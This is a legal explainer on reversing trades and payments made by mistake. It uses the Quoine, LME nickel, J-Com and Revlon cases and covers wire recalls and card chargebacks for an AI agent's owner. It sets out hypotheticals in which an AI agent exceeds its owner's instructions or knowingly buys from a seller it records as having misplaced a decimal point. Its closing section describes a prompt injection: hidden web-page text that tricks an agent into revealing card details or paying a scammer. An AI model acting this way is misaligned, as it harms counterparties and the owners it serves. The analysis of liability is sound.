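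The contracts were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. A claim that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched also failed, because those contracts entitled B2C2 to the bitcoin. The law on recovering a mistaken bank payment is different, because often no contract entitles the recipient to the money.

### The dissent

Judge Jonathan Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He thought it obvious that a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades as a mistake. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised a major error as soon as he looked. Mance objected that the majority's test would have required Boonen to know in advance that nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake. He wrote that people who use computers do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

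Mance would have let a court set the trades aside in equity. This would also have protected third parties, because the court could refuse if someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. B2C2's program had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this prevented a reversal.

The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without keeping any right to review the results, and that a court should not give them that right afterwards.

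Mance's approach seems fairer for trades at 250 times the market price, because no informed trader could have thought that price was genuine. It would help much less with smaller errors. The invented agent's purchase (a), at 12.5% above the last sale, could have been an error, a reaction to news or an urgent order, and a reasonable seller would not know which.

### An AI agent in place of B2C2's program

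The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. Boonen decided how B2C2's program would behave in an empty market, and he could explain in court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin. No one makes such decisions for an AI agent. The developers of its language model do not write a rule for each order it might place, and its owner may only have asked it to invest some savings, so neither is likely to have thought about the $45 a share that the hypothetical agent paid. This would be true even if the model always gave the same output for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

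The gap matters most when an AI agent profits from someone else's error. Suppose a faulty program offers shares at $4 instead of $40. An AI agent writes in its log that the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point, then buys 1,000 shares. If a human buyer had known this, the contract would be void. But neither the agent's developer nor its owner knew, so on a strict reading of the majority's test the owner keeps a profit of $36,000.

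Two academics quoted in the judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had warned that anyone who traded by algorithm might escape the doctrine altogether. The majority answered that the doctrine applies if the programmer foresaw the type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. That test covers an agent told to look for other people's errors, but not one told only to make money.

A court could instead treat the owner as knowing whatever the agent recorded in its log, much as a company can be treated as knowing what its employees know. This would go beyond the *Quoine* judgment, which concerned only what people knew, and it assumes that the law attributes the agent's acts to its owner. Mance's test would need less adjustment, because a judge can ask what a reasonable trader would have thought without deciding whether an agent can know anything. Even under the majority's test, an owner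 who read the log and let the agent continue could lose the profit.

The owner of a halted agent is usually in the opposite position, because their own agent made the mistake. They have to prove what the other side knew, and it makes little difference that their agent was unpredictable. Whoever sold the shares in item (a) had no obvious reason to suspect an error. The owner's case would be stronger if the agent had decided to bid $40 and a fault had changed the bid to $400. In *Quoine*, both sides accepted that the programs had set their prices as intended, so the judges did not have to consider an order changed by a fault.

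A central counterparty makes it even harder to undo a stock exchange trade for mistake. B2C2 argued that Quoine had stood between it and the buyers, so the buyers' mistake could not affect its contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this because Quoine's terms showed that users traded directly with each other. The argument would be much stronger on an exchange where a central counterparty stands between buyer and seller.

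### The nickel trades of 8 March 2022

Unlike Quoine, the London Metal Exchange (LME) had a contractual power to cancel trades. On 8 March 2022 it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion in total according to Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*. The traders who sued had traded deliberately, at prices both sides had accepted.

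The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) sets out the events. Nickel for delivery in three months opened on 7 March at just under $30,000 a tonne and closed at $48,078. Early the next morning it rose above $100,000. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and announced the cancellation at 12:05 p.m. Later investigation pointed to a short squeeze. Several firms, including the Chinese company Tsingshan, had large positions that lost money as nickel rose, and buying to close such positions pushed the price higher.

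The LME was worried about margin calls. If the morning's trades had stood and its clearing house had used their prices, members would have had to pay about $19.75 billion at short notice, and the LME expected at least five of them to default. The clearing house would then have taken over their positions and bought nickel to close them, which could have raised the price again and caused more defaults.

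Executives discussed two milder options. The first was to let the trades stand and calculate margin from the previous day's close, which would have required only $570 million more. But the clearing house would then have held too little collateral against trades made at up to $100,000. The second was to adjust the prices, as CME often does after an error in futures trading. They rejected this because the parties might never have agreed to trade at the new prices.

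Two American firms challenged the decision. The hedge fund Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The High Court ruled against both firms on 29 November 2023 in *R (Elliott Associates LP) v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Only Elliott appealed, and its appeal failed on 7 October 2024.

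A UK statute protects a recognised exchange from damages claims over its regulatory decisions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. Nobody alleged bad faith, so the firms asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and also argued that the LME had violated their right to property.

The LME's rules let it cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate", and the underlying legislation limits this power to exceptional cases. The Court of Appeal found that the morning's events were exceptional and that the LME did not need a published policy on when it would use the power.

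The court also held that this power is separate from the LME's rule on mistaken trades. A user who makes an error on the LME's electronic system can ask the exchange to contact the other side, which is free to refuse to cancel. The exchange can also void or reprice a trade under its published error policy. The owner of a malfunctioning agent would normally have to rely on this narrower rule.

The property claim failed too, but the appeal judges gave different reasons from the High Court. The High Court had decided that Elliott had no protected property because its trades had not finished the matching process that would have turned them into contracts of sale. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* reports that the appeal judges regarded the agreed trades as property that had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel. Other traders would face the same difficulty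 wherever an exchange's rules contain such a power.

### The traders' case

Elliott had forecast in 2021 that nickel prices would rise and bought options to purchase the metal at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne. On 8 March 2022, Elliott was selling nickel at a profit to willing buyers. The LME cancelled the trades to protect the market from defaults by other firms, and Elliott lost that profit. Jane Street said it sued because traders should be confident that "trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

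Elliott also complained that the LME had not asked for its views. Several LME members had telephoned the chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, about their likely margin calls, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. The High Court had given the LME "a wide margin of discretion" over whom to consult. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair. It still found this one fair, because the decision was urgent and the notice at 8:15 had warned that trades might be reversed. The court also thought Elliott had not identified anything it could have said that would have changed the outcome.

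The traders' best point was that at about 4:49 a.m. LME staff had switched off the price bands that rejected nickel orders too far from the market. Chamberlain did not know this when he cancelled the trades. The courts held that he did not need to, because he could see that the market was disorderly without knowing why.

In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) records that junior staff in Hong Kong had suspended the bands because they were blocking genuine trades. The exchange had trained the staff to keep such trades flowing, and had not told them to alert senior managers first. The price then rose from $60,000 to $101,365 in 79 minutes, faster than the bands would have allowed if they had worked as designed. Managers learned of the suspension a day later, and the LME did not tell the regulator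 for more than two months.

The LME accepted that its own systems had made its price rise faster, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. The traders were therefore right that the exchange had contributed to the disorder it used to justify the cancellation. This does not establish that they should have kept their profits, because the FCA found that large positions held outside the exchange were the main cause of the price rise, and working bands would probably have blocked many of the high-priced sales behind Elliott's claim. A fairer complaint is that the exchange made a serious error and the statute left traders with almost no way to claim compensation for it.

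### The J-Com order and the failed cancel command

In the J-Com case of December 2005, the Tokyo Stock Exchange failed to stop a mistaken order while it was still executing. A Mizuho Securities trader had offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 instead of one share at ¥610,000. The trader noticed within minutes and tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's system prevented this.

Because so few J-Com shares existed, Mizuho could not buy enough in the market to deliver all it had sold. Euromoney's *Japan* reports that Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share to close the position, about 50% more than its intended sale price. The total loss was ¥40.7 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange*.

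Mizuho sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion. According to The Peninsula, Mizuho said its claim covered sales completed after it had tried to cancel, and that the exchange was entirely to blame for them. On 4 December 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion and held that it bore some of the responsibility.

The exchange at first decided not to appeal, saying that an appeal would take too long and hinder improvements to its trading system, according to The Japan Times' *TSE won't appeal Mizuho ruling* (2009). Two weeks after the ruling, it paid ¥13.2 billion, including late-payment charges. But Mizuho appealed for more, and the exchange then appealed too, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice regarding judgment in litigation against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013). In July 2013, the Tokyo High Court upheld the finding that Mizuho was partly responsible. Excluding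 the late-payment charges, the award left Mizuho to bear about ¥30 billion of its loss.

The owner of a halted agent should keep a record of every attempt to cancel an open order, including the exact time and the broker's reply; switching off the agent doesn't create this record. The timing matters because an exchange is much easier to blame for sales it allowed after receiving a valid cancel command than for earlier ones.

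### Time, money and limits on liability

None of these claims produced a quick result, and none of the courts restored the disputed trades.

| Case | Time from the trades to the appeal ruling | Result for the party that sued |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine | 2 years 10 months | Won, with damages still to be decided |
| Nickel | 2 years 7 months | Nothing |
| J-Com | 7 years 7 months | ¥10.7 billion plus late-payment charges, paid after 4 years |

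B2C2 had asked the trial judge to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself. He refused because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, so B2C2 was left with a claim for money. Price changes during a long case can therefore affect which remedy the court grants, as well as the amount at stake.

An exchange's protection from liability can come from statute or from its contracts. The UK statute would have barred Elliott from damages even if the LME had acted irrationally, unless the human rights claim also succeeded. US federal courts have also held exchanges immune from damages claims over their regulatory decisions. Crypto exchanges often have to rely on their terms of use. Quoine's terms disclaimed responsibility for users' losses, but the Singapore Court of Appeal still held that Quoine had broken the contract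 by reversing the trades.

A lawsuit over item (a) would make little sense for the owner of the invented agent. The most it could recover is about $50,000, legal costs could easily exceed that, and a US exchange that refused to cancel the trade would probably be immune from damages. Once the exchange's refusal is final, the owner should normally sell the 10,000 shares, even if they still intend to sue someone.

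## Getting back a bank payment sent by mistake

The hypothetical agent's most expensive mistake was item (c), the $250,000 wire to the wrong payee. The owner's bank can cancel a payment only before it sends the payment instruction on. After that, the owner can ask for the money back through the banks (a recall) or sue the payee for restitution.

### Cut-offs for each type of payment

| Payment | When the payer can cancel it outright | What remains afterwards | Deadline for asking |
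|---|---|---|---|
| US wire (Fedwire) | Until the payer's bank sends it | Recall, if the payee's bank agrees | None |
| US batch payment (ACH) | Until the payer's bank sends the batch | Reversal for certain errors, otherwise recall | Five banking days after settlement for a reversal |
| US instant payment (FedNow, RTP) | In practice, never | Recall, if the payee's bank agrees | None that guarantees a refund |
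| Euro credit transfer | Until the payer's bank receives the order, or the business day before a future-dated payment | Recall, normally with the payee's consent | 10 business days for duplicates and technical faults, 13 months for a wrong account or amount |
| Euro instant payment | In practice, never, unless dated for later | As for a euro credit transfer | As for a euro credit transfer |
| Cross-border payment (Swift) | Until the payer's bank sends it | Recall, passed along the chain of banks | No common deadline |

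Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large dollar payments, carries transfers of up to one cent less than $10 billion. Forvis Mazars' *Federal Reserve Banks Payment System Updates* (2025) describes these transfers as immediate, final and irrevocable. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, a bank normally can't send Fedwire an order dated for a later day, so the payer can still cancel a future-dated wire before the bank sends it.

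Once a wire has settled, the payer's bank can send the payee's bank a return request. Fedwire sets no time limit on these requests, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Format Frequently Asked Questions*. But the payee's bank can refuse, and it may not reply. Hoot-E (2026), in *Ask Hoot-E*, a blog of the payments association EPCOR, says the request-and-response process is optional, although the Federal Reserve encourages it.

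The payer's bank also has to ask for the money back with a return request. Fedwire changed its message format in July 2025, and Federal Reserve Financial Services' *ISO 20022 Post-Implementation Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the payee's bank may reject a general inquiry sent instead, which delays any refund. The Federal Reserve has postponed planned improvements to the inquiry messages from November 2026 to November 2027, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service Upcoming Releases*.

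Mistaken payments are easier to reverse on ACH, the batch system that carries payrolls and many bill payments. The payer's bank can send a reversing entry, which takes the money back out of the payee's account without the payee's consent. The entry must reach the payee's bank within five banking days of settlement, and the error must be a duplicate, a wrong payee, a wrong amount or, in some cases, a wrong date. The reversal fails if the payee has emptied or closed the account.

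For other errors, or after five days, the payer's bank can ask the payee's bank to return the money. Since April 2025 the payee's bank has had to answer within ten banking days, but it can refuse. Since 18 September 2026 banks have also had to make ordinary ACH credits available by 9 a.m. on the settlement day, which lets payees spend the money sooner.

FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, and RTP, run by a company that large banks own, complete payments within seconds at any hour. Both raised their maximum payment to $10 million in 2025, so much larger mistakes can now become final almost at once. For these payments, limits on an account's activity are more useful than a recall because they can stop a payment before it leaves. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Effective June 24, 2025* (2025) announced new FedNow terms for such limits.

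For payments in euros, EU law determines when the payer loses the right to cancel. The European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, sets the recall rules. The payee's bank has 15 business days to answer a recall. If the payer gave a wrong account number, EU law requires both banks to help recover the money and, if that fails, to give the payer the information needed for a legal claim.

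Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name against the account number before a customer approves a transfer. This should catch many mistakes with account numbers, but not cases where an agent correctly enters the details of the wrong company. An agent could also approve the payment despite a mismatch warning.

Swift carries messages between banks but holds no money, so it cannot take a payment back. A cross-border payment may pass through several banks, and an intermediary can stop it if it still has the money when the recall request arrives. Otherwise the payee's bank decides whether to return the money under its own country's law, usually after asking the payee. Fees may reduce any sum that comes back, and if a bank converted the money into another currency, the exchange rate may have moved.

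US consumers have a stronger right when they send money abroad through a bank or transfer company. They can generally cancel within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient has already received the money. The Federal Reserve notes that the bank must honour the cancellation even if it cannot reverse its own Fedwire payment, in which case the bank bears the loss.

### Acceptance under Article 4A

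Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all US states have adopted, governs wires and most business payments through ACH and the instant systems. It also covers Fedwire payments from personal accounts, because the consumer error rules for electronic payments generally exempt Fedwire payments. Under Article 4A, the right to cancel a payment order depends on whether a bank has *accepted* it.

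The payer's bank accepts an order when it sends its own order onward to carry it out. The payee's bank accepts when it pays the payee, notifies the payee, or receives the full amount from the sending bank, whichever comes first. On Fedwire the money arrives with the order, so the payee's bank accepts almost immediately.

New York's version of the cancellation rule, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, lets a customer cancel by phone, electronically or in writing before the bank accepts the order, as long as the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act. If the bank and customer use a security procedure, such as a code or a digital key, the cancellation has to pass it too, unless the bank agrees otherwise. An owner who halts an agent by revoking every login may therefore lose the quickest way to cancel its payments. An unaccepted order lapses only after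 five business days, so the owner should cancel it explicitly.

After the payer's bank has accepted the order, it must agree to the cancellation and also cancel the order it sent onward. Once the payee's bank has accepted, that bank must agree as well, and the payment must have been unauthorised or have resulted from one of three mistakes by a sender:

- The order duplicated an earlier one.
- It named a payee who was not entitled to payment from the originator, the person who started the transfer.
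- It was for more than the payee was entitled to receive.

The last two depend on what the payee was entitled to, regardless of what the owner wanted. Suppose an agent pays a builder $250,000. If the owner owes the builder nothing, the payment qualifies for cancellation. If the owner owes $60,000, the banks can amend the order to that amount, and the builder has to return $190,000. But if the owner owes the full $250,000, the payment doesn't qualify, even if the owner had told the agent to wait a week.

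A payment system's rules cannot override these conditions. A US system therefore could not offer a general right to cancel wires that the payee's bank has already accepted, even if all its member banks wanted one.

Article 4A allows the payee's bank to agree to a cancellation but does not require it to, and the bank has little reason to hurry. If it returns the payment after the payee has withdrawn the money, it can recover from the payee only as far as the law of restitution allows. Banks therefore usually ask the payee first, and often want the payer's bank to promise to cover any loss. Unless the payer and its bank have agreed otherwise, the payer must reimburse the bank for the costs of an attempted cancellation after acceptance, including lawyers' fees, whether or not it succeeds.

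### Why the agent's payment counts as authorised

The owner will rarely succeed by arguing that they never authorised a payment to the wrong company. A payment order binds a customer who authorised it, or who is responsible for it under the law of agency. If the owner connected the agent to a bank account and told it to pay bills, that permission usually covers a payment the agent gets wrong.

A payment order can bind the customer even if their AI agent exceeded its instructions. If the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the order counts as the customer's, whether or not they authorised it. The main exception applies if the customer can prove that the order came neither from someone they had entrusted with payments nor from someone who gained access through a source they controlled. A customer who gave the agent the credentials would struggle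 to prove this. Although the law was not written with AI agents in mind, a court is unlikely to treat a program that the customer connected to the account as an intruder.

The bank can still be responsible if it ignored a safeguard. It must follow any written restriction it has accepted, such as a list of approved payees. It may also have agreed with the customer on a procedure for detecting errors, such as holding any second payment with the same invoice number. If the bank skips that check and sends a duplicate, the customer does not have to pay for it, provided the customer followed the procedure and the check would have caught the error. The customer must report the error within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank's notice of the payment.

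The rules protect customers much more when the bank makes the mistake. PocketLaw's *4A-303. Erroneous execution of payment order* includes an example from the official commentary in which a customer orders a payment of $1,000,000 and the bank sends $2,000,000. The customer owes the bank only $1,000,000, and the bank has to recover the rest from the payee. Under the New York State Senate's *Erroneous Execution of Payment Order*, the same applies if the bank sends a correct order twice. The customer has a year after receiving notice of the payment to object to the debit, but for a Fedwire payment must report the error within 30 days to keep the right to interest.

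An owner should therefore find out exactly what the agent sent. If the agent asked for one payment and the bank made two, the bank bears the risk that the second can't be recovered, but the owner usually bears that risk if the agent asked twice.

The customer is normally responsible for a wrong account number too. If the agent gives the right name but another company's number, the payee's bank can rely on the number unless it knows that the two conflict. The Federal Reserve describes an exception for customers who had no notice that the payee's bank might rely on the number, but a bank can give that notice in its account terms.

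### How often recalls succeed

There appear to be no official figures on how often recalls of mistaken payments succeed in the United States or the euro area. The closest figure is for fraud. The FBI reported that in 2024 its recovery team got banks to freeze, though not necessarily return, about two-thirds of the money in the cases it pursued. Recalls of mistaken payments might do better, because most accidental recipients do not plan to disappear with the money. However, the payer does not have the FBI contacting the payee's bank.

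The Citibank case below is only one example. Citibank sent recall notices within a day to professional investment firms whose names it knew, and got back about 43% of the money without a court ruling.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal. *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, describes how this happened.

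Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one. The easiest way to process this in Citibank's software was to enter a full repayment of the loan and divert the principal to an internal account. The software sent any payment out of the bank by default unless staff filled in three fields, and they filled in only one. Three people approved the transaction, but they all believed that one field was enough, so the extra reviews didn't catch the mistake. A warning then appeared that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The employee expected the interest to leave, so they clicked "yes".

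Citibank found the error at about nine the next morning during a routine comparison of accounts. It began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., about 20 hours after the payments. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million.

Their refusal made financial sense. Revlon seemed deeply insolvent, and its loan was not due for another three years and was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. The lenders who refused held $500 million in cash in place of claims worth roughly $100 million to $150 million on the market.

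Citibank filed its first lawsuit on 17 August, six days after the payment. The trial court quickly issued temporary orders that stopped the managers from moving the money, and the managers agreed to extend the orders until the trial over who owned the money.

### The discharge-for-value defence

Under New York law, someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. One exception applies if the recipient has changed its position so much in reliance on the payment that repayment would be unjust. Revlon's lenders relied on a different exception, *discharge for value*. It protects a creditor when a third party mistakenly pays a debt owed to that creditor, as long as the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

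The leading New York case is *Banque Worms* (1991). A company called Spedley told its bank to repay a loan from Banque Worms that was due, then changed its mind and named a different payee. Its bank sent nearly $2 million to Banque Worms anyway. New York's highest court let Banque Worms keep the money, reasoning that a creditor should be able to treat a payment as final if it was owed the money and did not know of any error.

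On 16 February 2021, the trial court ruled for Revlon's lenders on the same basis, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Judge Jesse Furman gave most weight to the amounts, because each lender had received what Revlon owed it to the cent, which looked like a deliberate repayment. He also thought it reasonable to assume that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had not sent nearly $1 billion by accident.

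This reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because a business that receives the exact amount a customer owes can't be expected to ask whether the customer meant to pay it. But Revlon's payment was unusual, unlike an ordinary paid invoice.

### Why the appeal court reversed the ruling

On 8 September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the trial ruling for two reasons. The first was that the lenders had notice of the mistake, because four warning signs would have led a careful investor to ask about the payment:

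- Revlon had to give three business days' notice before repaying early, and Citibank had to pass that notice on promptly. The lenders had received none.
- Revlon did not seem able to raise nearly $1 billion.
- It could have bought back much of the loan in the market at a fraction of its face value.
- Four days earlier, it had made an offer to other creditors in order to keep the loan from falling due early. This made no sense if Revlon was about to repay the loan.

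Furman had considered most of these signs and found innocent explanations for them. Revlon had raised more than $800 million in May, for example, and its billionaire owner, Ronald Perelman, had rescued it before. The appeal judges said that Revlon had used much of its collateral for the May borrowing, which made a second large loan less likely.

The two courts also applied different tests. Furman asked whether the lenders reasonably believed that the payment was genuine. The appeal judges reasoned that a recipient could reasonably believe this and still have notice of the mistake, if the warning signs would have led a prudent person to check. Revlon's lenders had no incentive to check, since learning of the mistake could only cost them money. The judges therefore considered a hypothetical recipient who would suffer a loss if the payment proved mistaken and could avoid the loss by asking.

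This test is demanding, since six of the ten managers did not know their clients had received the principal until Citibank told them. But a phone call to Citibank would have settled the matter, and none of the managers made one, including the four who learned of the principal before the recall notices arrived.

The second reason is that *Banque Worms* protects a creditor who is entitled to the money at the time of payment, and Revlon's loan was not due for three years. This gives creditors a clearer rule, because they can check a due date much more easily than they can guess what a prudent investor would have found suspicious.

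For the owner of a halted agent, the defence matters most when the agent pays someone else's debt. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent uses the firm's own money to pay a client's overdue $20,000 invoice. If the supplier had no notice of the mistake, it can keep the money, and the firm has to seek reimbursement from its client. An owner who accidentally pays their own overdue bill has an even weaker claim, because they owed the payee that money. If the bill was due next month, suing would be pointless, since the owner would soon have to pay it again.

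### Item (c), hour by hour

Suppose the owner owes the payee of the wire nothing. The times below are New York time.

| Time | What happens | Effect on the wire |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 a.m. | The agent gives the bank the instruction | The owner can still cancel |
| 9:22 | The bank sends the wire and the payee's bank receives the money | The payment is final |
| 9:35 | The owner halts the agent | None |
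| 9:36 | The owner asks the broker to file the request on item (a), due by 9:40 | None |
| 9:40 | The owner phones the bank's wire department and reports a payment to the wrong payee | The recall begins |
| 9:55 | The bank sends a return request and phones the payee's bank | The payee's bank can ask the payee or restrict the account |
| 10:15 | The owner writes to the payee, explains the error and asks it not to spend the money | The payee now has notice |

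The owner calls the broker first because the exchange has a fixed deadline and the wire recall does not. If the bank had not yet sent the wire, the owner should call the bank first, since a quick call could save the whole $250,000.

The owner should give the bank the wire's reference number and say that the payee was not entitled to the money, because that is one of the mistakes for which Article 4A allows cancellation. Saying that the agent malfunctioned would be true but less useful. The letter to the payee also matters, because a payee that spends the money after receiving the letter will find it hard to claim that it relied on the payment innocently.

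If the payee cooperates, its bank sends the $250,000 back in a new payment, possibly the same day, and the owner loses only the banks' fees. If the payee refuses or has not replied by early afternoon, the owner should hire a lawyer. A lawsuit over $250,000 can be worth its cost, unlike one over item (a). The lawyer can also ask a court to freeze the money, as Citibank did, without waiting for the banks to finish the recall.

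Now suppose the payee moved the money at 9:50, before anyone had contacted it. The recall will probably fail, because the payee's bank has nothing left in the account to return. The restitution claim usually survives, but its value depends on where the money went:

- *To another of the payee's accounts.* The payee still owes the full $250,000.
- *To the payee's own creditors.* Creditors who received money due to them, and knew nothing of the error, can normally keep it. The payee still owes the owner, because it has used the money to reduce its own debts.
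- *On something the payee would not otherwise have bought.* If a charity honestly believed that the wire was a donation and gave away an extra $100,000, a court might limit the owner's claim to $150,000.
- *To someone else, shortly before the payee went bankrupt.* The owner may have to share what is left with the other creditors. If they receive 20 cents on the dollar, the owner gets $50,000 and loses $200,000. An owner who can trace the money to a particular account may be able to claim that it never belonged to the payee, and so recover more.

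Speed will matter even more if Fedwire opens on more days. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) concerns expanding the service to 22 hours a day, six days a week. An agent could then send a final payment on a day when few people at either bank can handle a recall.

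## Disputing card payments and purchases made by an AI agent

Card payments are much easier to reverse than wires. A cardholder can ask for a *chargeback*, which returns the payment through the card network at the merchant's expense, even if the merchant objects. But the networks designed chargebacks for fraud, processing errors and merchants that break their promises. In item (d), the hypothetical agent spent $1,200 on a non-refundable hotel booking with a card its owner had given it, and the hotel is ready to provide the room.

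### How a chargeback works

A card purchase involves the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant's bank and the merchant. Suppose a hotel takes $1,200 for a stay, closes for repairs before the guest arrives and refuses a refund.

1. The guest disputes the charge with the issuing bank, which chooses the matching ground in the network's rules, in this case a service that the merchant did not provide.
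2. The issuing bank usually gives the guest a provisional credit and files the dispute. The network moves $1,200 from the hotel's bank to the issuing bank.
3. The hotel's bank takes the $1,200 from the hotel, usually with a fee. If the hotel has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss.
4. The hotel accepts the loss or replies with evidence, such as a record that the guest did stay.
5. If the evidence convinces the issuing bank, the hotel gets its money back and the guest loses the provisional credit. Otherwise the banks can argue for another round and then ask the network to arbitrate. The losing bank pays the disputed sum, which it may pass on to its customer, and fees that can run to hundreds of dollars.

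Visa and Mastercard generally give the issuing bank 120 days to file a dispute, counted from the purchase or, for a service that never arrived, from the date the customer expected it. The merchant's side then has about 30 days to reply under Visa's rules and 45 under Mastercard's. A $1,200 dispute is rarely worth taking to arbitration because of the fees.

Card networks accept disputes on four grounds: fraud, charges the issuing bank did not approve, processing errors, and complaints about what the merchant supplied. A hotel that charges twice for one booking has made a processing error, but this ground does not cover an agent that places two bookings, because the hotel has then made two valid sales.

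The merchant normally bears the loss from online fraud. If the issuing bank checked the cardholder's identity during the purchase, for example with a code sent to their phone, that bank usually bears the loss instead. This gives merchants a reason to want proof that an agent is acting for a real customer.

### The consumer's rights against the bank

Card network rules divide losses between banks and merchants. A US consumer's rights against their own bank come from federal Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal accounts. *Regulation E and Regulation Z Disputes* (Utah's Credit Unions, 2023) reminds lenders that Visa's rules and deadlines don't change their duties under these regulations, and says the consumer will win much of the time. If the law requires a refund but the network allows no chargeback, the bank bears the loss.

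The table combines the credit card rules in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* with the debit limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* and related provisions.

| | Credit card | Debit card or account transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Most the consumer pays for unauthorised use | $50, or nothing if the thief used only the card's details | $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, otherwise $500; no cap on some later transfers |
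| Deadline for reporting an error | 60 days after the first statement showing it, in writing | 60 days after the statement, by phone or in writing |
| Bank's deadline for a decision | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days if it gives provisional credit |
| Goods or services not delivered as agreed | Covered | Not covered |

If a thief takes $300 within two business days of the owner learning that a debit card is missing, and another $900 before the owner reports it, the owner can be liable for $500. Liability has no cap for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first theft, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

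A credit card also leaves the consumer in a better position during the dispute. They can withhold the disputed $1,200, and the issuer is not allowed to try to collect it or report it as overdue. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, and the consumer has to wait for the bank to return it. If the hotel closes, a debit cardholder has to rely on the card network's rules, because Regulation E does not treat a merchant's failure to deliver as an error.

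Business cards have less protection. The right to dispute billing errors covers only consumer credit. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use also applies to business cards, but an issuer and a business with ten or more employee cards can agree on a higher limit.

### When the owner gave the agent the card

Both regulations protect consumers against unauthorised payments, and both treat an agent's purchase much like one by a relative who has borrowed the card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit cards, *Comment for 1026.12* (2018), holds a cardholder who lets someone use a card liable even if that person exceeds their authority. If a woman lends her brother a card to buy $100 of groceries and he buys a $900 television, she owes the issuer $900 and has to recover it from him. The commentary on Regulation E has the same rule.

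An AI agent's owner cannot sue the agent. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, cites the law firm Gamma Law's point that software has no legal personhood in the United States. A court can only make the user, the developer, the platform or some other recognised party pay.

An owner who supplied the card would still have to pay, even if they argued that the borrowed-card rule does not apply to software. The rule concerns a person to whom the consumer supplied the card, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits the word "person" in Regulation E to human beings and organisations. But an unauthorised transfer must also come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is only a tool, the consumer made the payment, and if the company running the agent made it, the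 consumer had supplied that company with the card. An owner whose agent found a card saved in a browser and used it without permission has a better case, because they never supplied that card to anyone.

The owner is responsible for new purchases until they tell the bank that the agent may no longer use the card. Halting the agent does not notify the bank. If the owner phones the bank at 9:45 and a delayed purchase goes through at 9:50, the owner has a good argument that it was unauthorised. Without the call, the owner would probably be responsible for that purchase.

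### Four kinds of bad purchase

The table shows whether the owner can dispute a charge as unauthorised in four situations, with the second split by what the scammer obtained.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details and uses them | Yes | Yes |
| A scammer tricks the agent into revealing the card details, then uses them | Probably | Probably |
| A scammer tricks the agent into making a payment | Arguable | Doubtful |
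| The agent exceeds clear instructions | No | No |
| The agent follows vague instructions badly | No | No |

The existing rules cover a stolen credential even if the thief took it from the company that runs the agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give the example of a consumer who shares account details with a merchant or lender whose computers a criminal then hacks. The criminal's transfers are unauthorised. The consumer's carelessness does not increase their liability, so a bank cannot refuse a refund on the grounds that the consumer should not have trusted an AI company with the card.

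*A tricked agent* is harder to classify. A scammer can hide text in a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its owner. If the agent reveals the card number and the scammer uses it, the closest precedent is a caller tricking a consumer into reading out a card number. The Bureau says that such a consumer has not supplied the card to the caller, and the same reasoning should apply to a tricked agent.

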